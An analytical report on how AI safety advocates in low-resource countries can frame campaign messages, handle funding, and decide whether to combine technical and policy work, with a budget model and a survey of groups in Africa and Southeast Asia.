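The best evidence on campaign messages comes from a British experiment that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports these scores:

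| Harm from AI | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scale seems to be relative to the most effective message, which scores 100, so the 14 is not the percentage of readers willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that were already happening or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

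*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and extinction again came last, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper offers three explanations from earlier psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives.

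The two studies agree on the worst message but not on the best, since job losses ranked only in the middle in the British study. Sources also disagree about whether fear of losing control of AI is fading. The LessWrong essay reports that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years and attributes these figures to the Seismic Foundation, but Trippenbach, who works there, and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60%.

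How an advocate tells a story matters as well as its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics. The dosing campaign would probably raise more concern by describing one named patient than by citing an error rate.

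Extinction may still be a suitable subject for a private meeting. The campaign group ControlAI, with three staff, used warnings of catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures publicly. Legislators can ask questions in a half-hour meeting, whereas passers-by asked to sign a petition usually won't. Talking about extinction may not distract people from other harms. The LessWrong essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which such messages raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

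### Why the British results may not transfer

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists as a possible failure that messages which work in an experiment might not bring people into a real campaign. Applying findings from Britain to a low-resource country adds further doubt.

A Briton who reads about environmental damage from AI may already have heard of a fight over a data centre, but most low-resource countries have few data centres, and some of their governments want more. A message about environmental damage could still work where a new centre would compete with households for scarce electricity or water. In *Mobilising against two existential threats* (2026), the Filipino activist Walden Bello calls for a worldwide movement against data centres to resist both climate change and AI. He published it on a socialist website and was inspired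 by Lula's election victory in Brazil. This left-wing framing might help to recruit the left, but if voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, other parties have a reason to oppose it.

Signing a petition is also riskier in a country where the police might read the list of names. Unlike most of the British participants, someone who has never heard of AI needs to be told what it is before hearing any argument about its harms.

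Warnings about extinction could even work better in some places. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception to their theory, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They explain that mass destruction was not abstract to the millions of people who had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, people in eastern Congo or Sudan might find a story about AI and mass death easier to imagine than people in Surrey do. This is only a guess, and a story about armed drones would probably move them more than one about superintelligence.

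Research from poorer countries is beginning to appear. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey experiment in Brazil, India, South Africa and China. Each respondent chooses between two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. This is a good way to test whether people see safety as a threat to development, because it makes them choose between safety and innovation. It does not measure whether anyone would sign a petition or march for the proposal they prefer.

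Nobody seems to have published a trial like the British one from a low-resource country. Such a trial need not be expensive, since Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for experiments in both Britain and the United States. For a similar sum, a Kenyan university could run an online test of messages about wrong doses, mobile-money scams, job losses and extinction. Reaching people without internet access would require interviewers and cost more.

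### Growth, crisis and the mainstream

Outreach can do harm if it leads people to distrust the whole subject. Renan Araujo, who worked on Condor Camp in Brazil, gave this warning in June 2023 in a post listed under *Building the field of AI safety* on the EA Forum. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and that funded much of the early work on AI safety. Araujo divided the history of this work in low- and middle-income countries into three phases.

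In the growth phase, which lasted until November 2022, funding was easy to get and organisers ran many experiments. They often presented AI safety as a concern for future generations, which seemed remote compared with more pressing local problems. Araujo thought it was better to explain how a rare disaster could damage schools, health care and the economy, as COVID-19 had. Few officials were paying attention, so mistakes seemed to do little harm.

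The crisis phase lasted from November 2022 to March 2023. The collapse of FTX removed much of the money, and scandals over racism and sexual harassment involved prominent people in effective altruism. Araujo cites what he calls anecdotal evidence from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were warning newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Many projects stopped. Some organisers stayed away even after funding resumed, because they had family bills to pay and could not risk another gap in income.

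The mainstream phase began in March 2023. ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made extreme risks much easier to discuss, but many other groups wanted officials' attention. Araujo feared that an official who had one amateurish meeting about AI safety would dismiss the subject and turn to another interest group. He thought most newcomers should start by teaching a few colleagues, ask experienced people for criticism, and approach decision-makers only once they had a good record.

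He cited no documented case of an official put off in this way, and he wrote quickly, drawing mostly on Brazil. The mechanism is still plausible, especially in a small government. Suppose a volunteer tells the only official in Lilongwe who handles AI that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and then gets Malawi's data protection law wrong. A doctor who asks the same official a month later for dosing tests may not get a meeting, and she would have no other department to try, as she would in London.

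Araujo also saw a risk in waiting, since other people might set the terms of the debate first. That risk has grown since 2023. Presidents and prime ministers now discuss frontier AI at the UN, and the policy researcher Chinasa Okolo told the February 2026 panel that suppliers are "bombarding" African governments with AI products they often do not need. Officials will therefore hear from suppliers even if no safety advocate speaks to them.

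Newcomers can also learn from more people now that South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria have their own organisations. The founder of AI Safety Nigeria complains in *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* that African researchers and the best-known safety teams still operate in "parallel universes". But a student in Lagos who wants to influence policy can now draft a paper for a local group with a better record than hers and let its staff decide whether it is ready, instead of staying silent or meeting a minister alone.

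### What a small group achieved in Canada

AI Governance and Safety Canada, a nonpartisan nonprofit, shows what such a group can do with little money in a rich country without a frontier developer. Its founder began in 2022 with a one-year grant to connect Canadians who worried about advanced AI. The grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, the US-based fund that later supported WhiteBox.

The organisers then decided that influencing the government mattered most, which made their usual American donors unsuitable. American money could look like foreign interference and damage the group's credibility, and the donors were charities that could not fund its main political work. The organisers turned to about 50 members of their own community for funding, with modest success, and incorporated in April 2023. By that autumn they had ended their contracts with paid helpers, and the director was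 working unpaid.

The group brought in about C$40,000 in 2024 and C$80,000 in 2025. On 1 September 2025 it had nothing in the bank and owed a supplier C$4,000, and the director had reached the limit on three personal credit cards. An appeal raised C$20,000 the next day. In 2026 donors have given or pledged C$150,000, which still pays for only one full-time employee.

Its public campaigns and its work with officials had sharply different results. The organisers spent five months planning a national series of public conversations but found no major sponsor. In January 2025 they launched a coalition to make AI an election issue, with events in four cities, but it failed to get public attention. An early election left them three months to prepare instead of ten, and relations with Donald Trump dominated the campaign.

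The policy papers did better than the public campaign. According to the director, the government adopted the main recommendation of both the 2023 and the 2024 papers, and few other organisations had asked for the same things. The 2025 paper was ready just as the minister for AI opened a 30-day consultation. Hundreds of emails led to dozens of meetings and six invitations to testify to parliamentary committees. A video of one hearing then drew 2.3 million views, far more attention than the campaign had received.

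These claims come from a fundraising appeal, and the government might have adopted the recommendations anyway. A former adviser to a Canadian senator confirmed having come across the group's work in the job, and had assumed that the organisation was larger. The director admits that superintelligence is still not a political priority in Ottawa. Even so, the record is impressive for about C$120,000 over two years and a great deal of unpaid work.

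A group in Malawi could copy the short policy papers and the preparation for consultations, but it would find it harder to raise money the same way. Canada has enough well-off supporters to raise C$20,000 in a day, and a Malawian director with no savings or credit could not have worked unpaid for as long. Canada also has two famous AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were already speaking to its government and press.

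### Taking foreign money

Many groups in poor countries must therefore accept foreign money or go without funding. The risk depends partly on what the money pays for. Canadian and British public funds paid for the AI questions in the South African survey, and a government can use those results without adopting anybody's policy. A foreign-funded campaign to defeat a bill is much easier to attack. The law may also forbid it. India, for example, bars organisations of a political nature from accepting foreign contributions.

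A group could use foreign grants for research and courses, and raise money at home for campaigns. But in 2025 the Canadian group could apply for several important grants only for its non-political work, and it blames this for many of the rejections. Keeping political and non-political work apart also requires separate accounts, which a small organisation may not have time to maintain. A campaign that asks only for a better chatbot contract, though, can be cheap enough that doctors and patients' groups could fund it themselves.

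### Does safety sound foreign or anti-development?

Some governments suspect that safety rules will hold them back, as Nigeria's remark about "paranoia" and Pakistan's about "gatekeeping" showed at the UN. Araujo saw a precedent in environmental policy, where Brazilian presidents of both left and right have described conservation as a rich-country luxury that poorer countries have to pay for. He expected many developing countries to focus mainly on keeping up in AI.

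African critics at the February 2026 panel accused AI products of foreign control instead. Kenya's special envoy on technology objected to systems that make Africa dependent and take its data while the profits go elsewhere, which he called "digital neocolonialism". He thought some scientists should study rogue AI, but said the existential threats to Africa were immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and people's ability to make their own choices. An advocate would lose this audience by opening with superintelligence, but would be offering what the envoy asked for by proposing a contract that lets Kenya test a model and switch suppliers.

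Advocates can urge caution about AI without opposing development. Okolo argued that hospitals, teachers' pay and reliable electricity would often solve problems better than AI. On that view, a chatbot for nurses that fails in their language wastes development money, so testing it first protects the budget.

Advocates could also start from local harms, but they need records of them. When Okolo searched AI incident databases for "Africa", they redirected her to "African American". Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town described AI-assisted disinformation around African elections, often aimed at women in politics. Twenty documented cases of this kind would give a Kenyan legislator more reason to act than an example from Britain.

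Local leadership probably also helps, though there is little evidence on how much. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages raised support for regulation, and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The experiment did not compare local and foreign speakers. A campaign with a local speaker may also still have an agenda chosen abroad. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* opens with the question of what it means, as a Brazilian, to work on existential risk in a way that meets the region's own needs, which a national branch has not considered if it only translates an American campaign.

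Advocacy that starts with local harms can become deceptive. Suppose a group talks to officials only about scams, while its donors fund it to build support for a treaty banning superintelligence. An official who later reads the donors' website will wonder what else the group left out, and may stop trusting its evidence on scams. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that advocates can mention both local harms and superintelligence without weakening either concern. Advocates should say at the first meeting who funds them and what else they are campaigning for.

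## Doing technical and policy work together or separately

A group that campaigns for dosing tests could also run them. Whether it should depends on the third premise, that technical and governance work strengthen each other enough for a combination to beat specialising. Most of the support for that premise so far comes from single tasks, such as a contract clause that a lawyer cannot finish without an engineer. But the two can work together briefly on such a clause without sharing a director, a budget or a degree course.

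### Reasons to combine them

One reason to do technical and policy work in the same organisation is cost. Every organisation needs a director, accounts, a legal form and someone to write grant applications before it can start its work, and two organisations pay for all this twice.

Small groups avoid part of the expense by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants for other people's projects and handles the paperwork for a percentage. A Californian charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, does this for the research fellowship described in ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* and for a student-led group in Manila, according to AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. The fee is 8% in the budget of AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. *SEA Observatory*, Lee's proposal for a database of Southeast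 Asian AI policies, allows 9%. Because the fee is a percentage, two projects that split a sum pay the same total as one project that receives all of it, so sponsorship removes much of the saving from a merger. However, a sponsor does not supply a director, so two separate groups still need one each.

Another reason is that few people are qualified, and some of them work for more than one separate organisation. Gathoni Ireri, who led the study on Africa-centric evaluations, works for ILINA in Kenya and is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. Lexley Villasis is president of AI Safety Diliman and also works on a project for Safe AI Philippines, another Manila group.

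Scarcity is also a poor reason to make each person do both jobs. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to build a test and forty to write a legal brief, and a lawyer needs the reverse. If each does one of both, they have two tests and two briefs after fifty hours. If each does only the work they are faster at, they have five of each in the same time.

The best reason to combine technical and policy work is that some rules fail without technical knowledge. The Philippines is negotiating the terms of a data-centre hub for Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the AI supply chain. The hub's planned demand is three gigawatts, according to Senate records. Safe AI Philippines' *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub* identifies a fault in the country's list of goods that need an export permit. The list rates chips by their speed with 64-bit numbers and gives graphics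 chips a weight of only 0.3, while AI mostly runs on much shorter numbers. A chip needs a permit if it scores 70, but Nvidia's H100 scores only about 20. The newer B200 is several times more capable for AI and scores about 12, so the list gets worse at catching AI chips as they improve.

The fault also affects inspections. Officials may enter a building to check how its owner uses listed goods, but they can't inspect a data centre on this basis because AI chips are not on the list. According to Safe AI Philippines, a cabinet committee could fix this by adding an entry for them, without a new law. An engineer could spot the wrong metric but would probably not know about the committee, while a lawyer could know about the committee but would probably miss the metric.

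Still, one person found the fault by reading quickly through the rules. Safe AI Philippines and a separate youth policy organisation want $10,000–50,000 for a joint follow-up project, mostly to pay volunteers for more of their time. The case shows that somebody has to connect the two kinds of knowledge, and that two organisations can arrange this between themselves.

The last reason is that students often do not know what they are good at. ILINA's 2026 fellowship has separate governance and technical tracks. In the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA asks governance applicants for a background in social science or the humanities, and technical applicants for Python and quantitative skills. These criteria would point someone like Ireri, whose degree is in psychology, towards governance, yet she went on to lead a paper about testing models. A student who has tried both subjects has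 a better basis for choosing between them than her degree.

That argument applies only to the first few weeks. AI Safety Nepal sensibly plans to start with a five-week discussion course for people from different disciplines ($5,527), followed by three months of mentoring for three to five research or governance projects ($5,500). Participants learn together early on, when doing so has few drawbacks, and then focus on one project.

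### Reasons to keep them apart

People who do two jobs may do both badly. CAIRN, a proposed centre for African AI governance, would do no technical work, but its founder, the health economist Alex Hakuzimana, lists divided attention among the most likely causes of failure. He expects that needing consulting income would delay everything by six to twelve months, and he warns against covering too many countries or themes. His plan for the second half of 2026 nevertheless included scoping an assessment of six countries, holding at least 20 conversations with funders and officials, choosing a country to register in, recruiting advisers and applying for two grants.

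So a person can be overloaded even within a single subject, because overload depends on the number of projects per person. A technical track would still add to the overload at CAIRN, because Hakuzimana would have to recruit engineers and judge their work in a field outside his own.

The volunteers of AI Safety East Africa teach both technical safety and governance. In 2025 they received more than 150 applications, accepted 40 learners and gave 22 of them certificates in these subjects. They paid for everything themselves, and the group is asking for between $500 and $5,000. Several promising technical and governance projects later stalled because nobody had time to support them. Divided attention may have contributed, but projects could easily have stalled in a group with no income even if it had covered only one subject.

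A related worry is that covering both would make the work shallow. WhiteBox argued for depth in its first proposal on Manifund, saying that other beginner courses covered many topics and that hardly anyone had tried to build deep expertise in one. The founders had the equivalent of 1.9 full-time staff. They planned to spend 70% of their time finding and training people and 20% improving their own skills, so a governance track would have had to take time from one or the other.

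How much depth a course needs depends on what its graduates will do. A researcher who wants to explain what part of a neural network computes needs months of practice, far more than a legislator needs. AI Safety Asia's *Building National Capacity* describes a session for parliamentarians that covers the vocabulary of language models, compares regulatory frameworks and has participants try to jailbreak a chatbot. This is probably enough to make a member of parliament suspicious of a supplier who says that a model cannot misbehave, but it would not prepare anyone for WhiteBox's research phase.

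Advocacy can also bias research. A group that has campaigned for a rule against unchecked doses will want the chatbot to fail its test, and it can make that more likely by choosing hard questions. It can reduce this bias by publishing the questions and the pass mark before anyone runs the test, and by asking an outsider to grade a sample of the answers. Splitting the group in two would help less than it seems if the same donor paid both halves and hoped the chatbot would fail.

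The Philippine proposal shows a subtler version of the problem. Its promoters tell officials that stronger controls would make the country a more trusted host for data centres, and they tell donors that controls in many such countries would make the AI race slower and more expensive. They acknowledge the tension, but argue that a trusted host can win a larger share of the data centres even while controls everywhere reduce the total. That is possible, but an audit by people who hope both to attract data centres and to slow the AI race needs review by someone who shares neither hope, particularly where it recommends more control.

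Finally, some funders want one clear goal. A foundation that pays for interpretability research may not want to pay for briefings to senators, and a government research fund may not be allowed to. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* separates funders' general applications from their calls for particular kinds of work, and a joint body can apply to both if it keeps separate accounts. AI Safety South Africa has similarly received $117,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluations.

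A single clear goal does not guarantee money either. WhiteBox Research said in mid-2024 that it was seeking $136,240, and the grant it received that September covered only the smaller of its two plans for a second cohort. Lee's database, listed on Manifund under both technical safety and governance, raised nothing there towards its $120,547 budget, though this could have many causes.

### A budget model

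A simple model shows when saved overheads are worth the loss of focus. Suppose a donor has a budget *B* for one year. Every organisation costs *F* before it does anything useful, and a body that does both kinds of work loses a share *d* of its output to divided attention. With constant returns, meaning that each further dollar buys the same amount of work, the output is:

- one joint body: (*B* − *F*)(1 − *d*)
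- two separate bodies: *B* − 2*F*

The joint body produces more when *d* is below *F*/(*B* − *F*). With a budget of $300,000 and a fixed cost of $100,000, it produces more as long as divided attention wastes less than half the output. With a budget of $2 million and the same fixed cost, the loss must be below about 5%. A merger therefore suits poor groups much better than rich ones. Cheap administration weakens the case even for poor groups. If a fiscal sponsor reduced the fixed cost to $30,000, the limit for the $300,000 budget would fall from 50% to 11%.

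The donor could instead fund a body that does only technical work or only governance. That body pays the fixed cost once and loses nothing to divided attention, so it produces *B* − *F*, which is more than either arrangement above. With constant returns, then, the donor should fund only one kind of work. The third premise holds only if returns diminish or work on one track makes the other more productive.

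Both tracks plausibly have diminishing returns. A ministry learns more from the first test of a chatbot in Twi than from the fiftieth, and the first competent comment on a draft law probably has more effect than the tenth. Suppose the output of each track is the square root of the money spent on it, and a joint body splits its money evenly. A single-track body then produces √(*B* − *F*). The joint body produces 2 × √((*B* − *F*)/2) × (1 − *d*), which is about 1.41 times as much before the loss from divided attention. It produces more than the single-track body when *d* is below about 29%, whatever the budget.

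The table gives the output of each arrangement, assuming a fixed cost of $100,000 and a loss of 20%. The units are meaningful only for comparison.

| Arrangement | Budget of $300,000 | Budget of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One single-track body | 14.1 | 43.6 |
| One joint body | 16.0 | 49.3 |
| Two separate bodies | 14.1 | 60.0 |

The joint body does best at the smaller budget, and the two separate bodies do best at the larger one, overtaking the joint body at about $380,000 a year. A group that starts out doing both technical and policy work might therefore do well to split once it can afford a second director.

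Suppose returns are constant again, but each track raises the other's output by a share *h*. A joint body that loses 20% of its output to divided attention then produces more than a single-track body if *h* is above 25%. The Philippine export list suggests that *h* can be much larger in some cases, since the power to inspect is worth nothing when the list leaves out the chips. However, two organisations that talk to each other could get much of the same help without that loss. Mutual help is a good reason for a country to do both kinds of work, but a weaker reason to do them in one organisation.

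The model is an illustration, not evidence, because nobody has measured *F* or *d* for any of these groups and the square root was chosen only for convenience. The fixed cost of $100,000 is also too high for many of the groups. WhiteBox, for example, asked for $73,460 to run its whole programme for nine months.

### How existing groups divide the work

The organisations below have made different choices. The figures come from their own accounts and funding appeals.

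| Organisation | Kind of work | Staff or money | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox | One technical subject | 1.9 full-time posts, $73,460 sought for nine months | 13 participants in the first cohort, ten of whom reached the research phase |
| AI Safety South Africa | Mostly technical, with policy work through partners | Two grants worth $251,000 | Two introductory courses with over 100 participants each, then the Cape Town fellowship |
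| University of Cape Town hub | Both, led by two institutions | The governance partner has a team of 13 | Courses, research and advice to governments, many still planned |
| ILINA | Governance, plus a technical track | $5,000 per fellow in 2026 | Seminars from April to June, then projects from August to November |
| AI Safety Diliman | Both in principle, governance first | Support from Kairos, a nonprofit that backs new AI safety groups | One governance cohort |
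| AI Safety Asia | Mostly governance | $60,000 sought for one summit session and its follow-up | Contact with over 2,000 professionals in 16 countries since 2024 |
| CAIRN (proposed) | Governance only | One founder, $27,800 sought for six months | None yet |

AI Safety South Africa relies on partners more than any of the others do. It ran the Cape Town fellowship, while the Cooperative AI Foundation provided research direction and mentors, the university provided research positions and infrastructure, and a fourth organisation helped with operations. This let a small team offer mentors from Google DeepMind and MIT without hiring them. However, the four organisations had to agree, which takes time that isn't included in budgets.

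Its link to policy work, the March workshop with the Policy Innovation Lab, cost even less, and the two groups' work overlapped more than their names suggest. One of the lab's researchers is using mechanistic interpretability to adapt models to African settings. Two of his colleagues presented a way of splitting a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, into separate moral components that an auditor could examine. The lab evidently took up technical research because its policy questions about auditing required it.

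The hub at the University of Cape Town comes closest to a joint institution, but its two leaders come from different organisations. Jonathan Shock runs the university's AI initiative, and Rachel Adams heads the Global Center on AI Governance. The hub's technical plans include small tools for detecting disinformation in African languages, ways to test African-trained systems, and more computing power for researchers (UCT AI Initiative, *Research & Innovation Focus*). Its governance side offers African governments quick research and support at international meetings (UCT AI Initiative, *Policy & Governance Work*). The UCT AI Initiative says that students can take an interdisciplinary course on AI safety or a technical one in the mathematics department, and that a separate curriculum for policymakers is planned.

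The governance partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, already had a large output. It counts more than 45 publications and 70 speaking engagements in a year, as well as 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts. The hub's results are harder to judge. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists influence on policy in at least two African countries without naming them, which sounds more like a target than an achievement. If the hub succeeds, it will be evidence for having two specialised institutions share a grant, but only weak evidence for having one institution do both technical and policy work.

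ILINA began with governance. The research priorities in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include using existing legal standards to prevent catastrophes and finding actions that governments in the Global South could take. Its technical track is separate, which keeps the projects deep, but ILINA still has to find competent mentors for both tracks. It has also sought money to raise stipends to $12,000, which it says is in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, and having a second track makes each such increase more expensive.

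AI Safety Diliman says it trains people for alignment research or governance work, but it started with governance. One of its first projects still included a technical element, a small evaluation of language models. According to the Manila Bulletin, participants examined how the models answer questions about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, the Philippine vice-president, and whether the answers change with the wording or the language. The project combined technical and governance work within a few weeks, and the group didn't have to build a technical programme first.

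AI Safety Asia works mainly by bringing people together. It sought $60,000 for a ministerial session on AI crises at the Indian summit in February 2026, and for follow-up calls and a short memo. Its goal was to be designing three or four concrete proposals jointly with governments, at least one of them backed by a senior official. The session took place, with Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang among the speakers. AI Safety Asia (2026), published only two weeks later, describes the discussion but mentions no such proposal. The organisation has also produced regional research. It held the six roundtables behind Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, which covers eleven countries. Its technical lead is Lee, whose main proposal, the policy database, was also governance work.

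AI Safety Zambia, a new group in Lusaka, is trying to combine technical and policy work from the start. Its *Making AI Safe for Zambia* sets out plans for adversarial tests of frontier models, a public register of scams and deepfakes, and work on governance. Reports of voice-clone scams could show the testers what to try, and the test results could give a regulator something to act on. But doing all three could also exhaust a small team within a year.

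Full mergers of technical and policy work are rare among these groups. Most have one main line of work and get the rest from partners, from people who work in two places, or from a single project that spans both. It is not possible to tell from these cases which design works best, because the groups also differ in age, country and funding, and a convenor's 2,000 contacts cannot be compared with ten trained researchers.

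### Teaching first, policy later

A group can also do both kinds of work, one after the other. Araujo recommended that newcomers start with teaching and work with officials later. Their early mistakes then happen in a classroom, where mistakes do little harm, rather than in a minister's office.

Something similar happened in Manila in less than a decade, though across several organisations. WhiteBox began teaching interpretability in 2024. Kyle Reynoso, who became its learning director, later gave an introductory talk for AI Safety Diliman. Safe AI Philippines ran courses to help people move into AI safety, and it says that one of its fellows got the phrase "catastrophic AI risk" into a House resolution for the first time. Safe AI Philippines is now one of ten civil society groups advising a House working group on an AI bill.

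The objection is that there is little time to influence the rules. The Philippine talks on the data-centre hub should finish around the end of 2026. At the House working group's second meeting on 13 July, researchers from the University of the Philippines presented a brief based on a forum they had held less than seven weeks earlier, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026). A group that was still planning its first course in July missed that meeting.

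CAIRN makes the same argument about the African Union. Hakuzimana calls the first phase of the continental AI strategy the narrowest and most consequential window. But his timetable set a deadline of December 2026, the month that phase ends, for an interim memo on the main research project. An organisation that does not exist yet can rarely be ready in time to influence a policy process already under way. The university researchers in Manila acted quickly because they already had a programme, an audience and some standing with Congress.

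Consultation timetables can also change. South Africa has withdrawn its draft AI policy, which had a 60-day public comment period and a final version due by March 2027, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm. Anyone who stopped building a course to write a submission gave up work they could count on finishing for a consultation that collapsed. They can reuse their submission when the next draft comes out, but anyone who finished their course first can also comment on that draft.

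Suppose, for illustration, that a new group has a 5% chance of persuading officials now and would have a 15% chance after a year of teaching, but there is a 50% chance that the opportunity will be gone by then. Waiting gives the group a 7.5% chance of success. Trying now and again next year gives it about 12%, if a failed first attempt does no harm. Trying now is still better unless failing cuts the second attempt's chance of success by about two-thirds.

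The case for waiting depends on how much damage a poor first impression does. In a small government with one official for AI, it might well do enough to justify waiting. In Manila, where ten groups advise the same committee, an unimpressive brief would probably just go unread.

A national government could even reverse the order. If it trains engineers for five years before it writes any rules, many of them will have left for jobs abroad by the time it wants to hire them. Requiring a test in one health contract creates paid work for a tester straight away, and the first test shows what the next course should teach. The government can do this without a finished regulator or a large pool of graduates.

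### Which meaning of "jointly" survives

Different people should generally do the technical and policy work, because specialists get more done. A few officials should do both, such as the one who decides whether a chatbot has passed its test, and a country with only one trained evaluator will sometimes need her to help the lawyers.

A group with a small budget and no partner nearby can reasonably do both technical and policy work. AI Safety Zambia may be in that position. A group in Cape Town or Manila can work with others nearby, so it has less to gain from combining the two. The case for combining them also weakens as a group's budget grows, so a joint organisation should plan for its testers and advocates to separate eventually.

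A joint curriculum in AI safety and AI governance makes sense at the beginning. Students lose little by spending a few weeks on both subjects, and some will discover that they chose the wrong one. After that, future researchers need to study one subject in depth, while officials need a practical course that covers both.

The joint national plan is the most defensible option because it lets every organisation specialise. Segun and colleagues propose an action plan of this kind for Africa. It combines an African safety institute, tests in at least 25 African languages, public education and a yearly policy forum, and a different body could run each of them. But a strategy could easily include all four without connecting them. To prevent that, the plan should name the official who receives each test result and specify what she may do with it. In the Philippines, for example, an engineer who notices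 that the export list omits AI chips should be able to look up which committee can change it.
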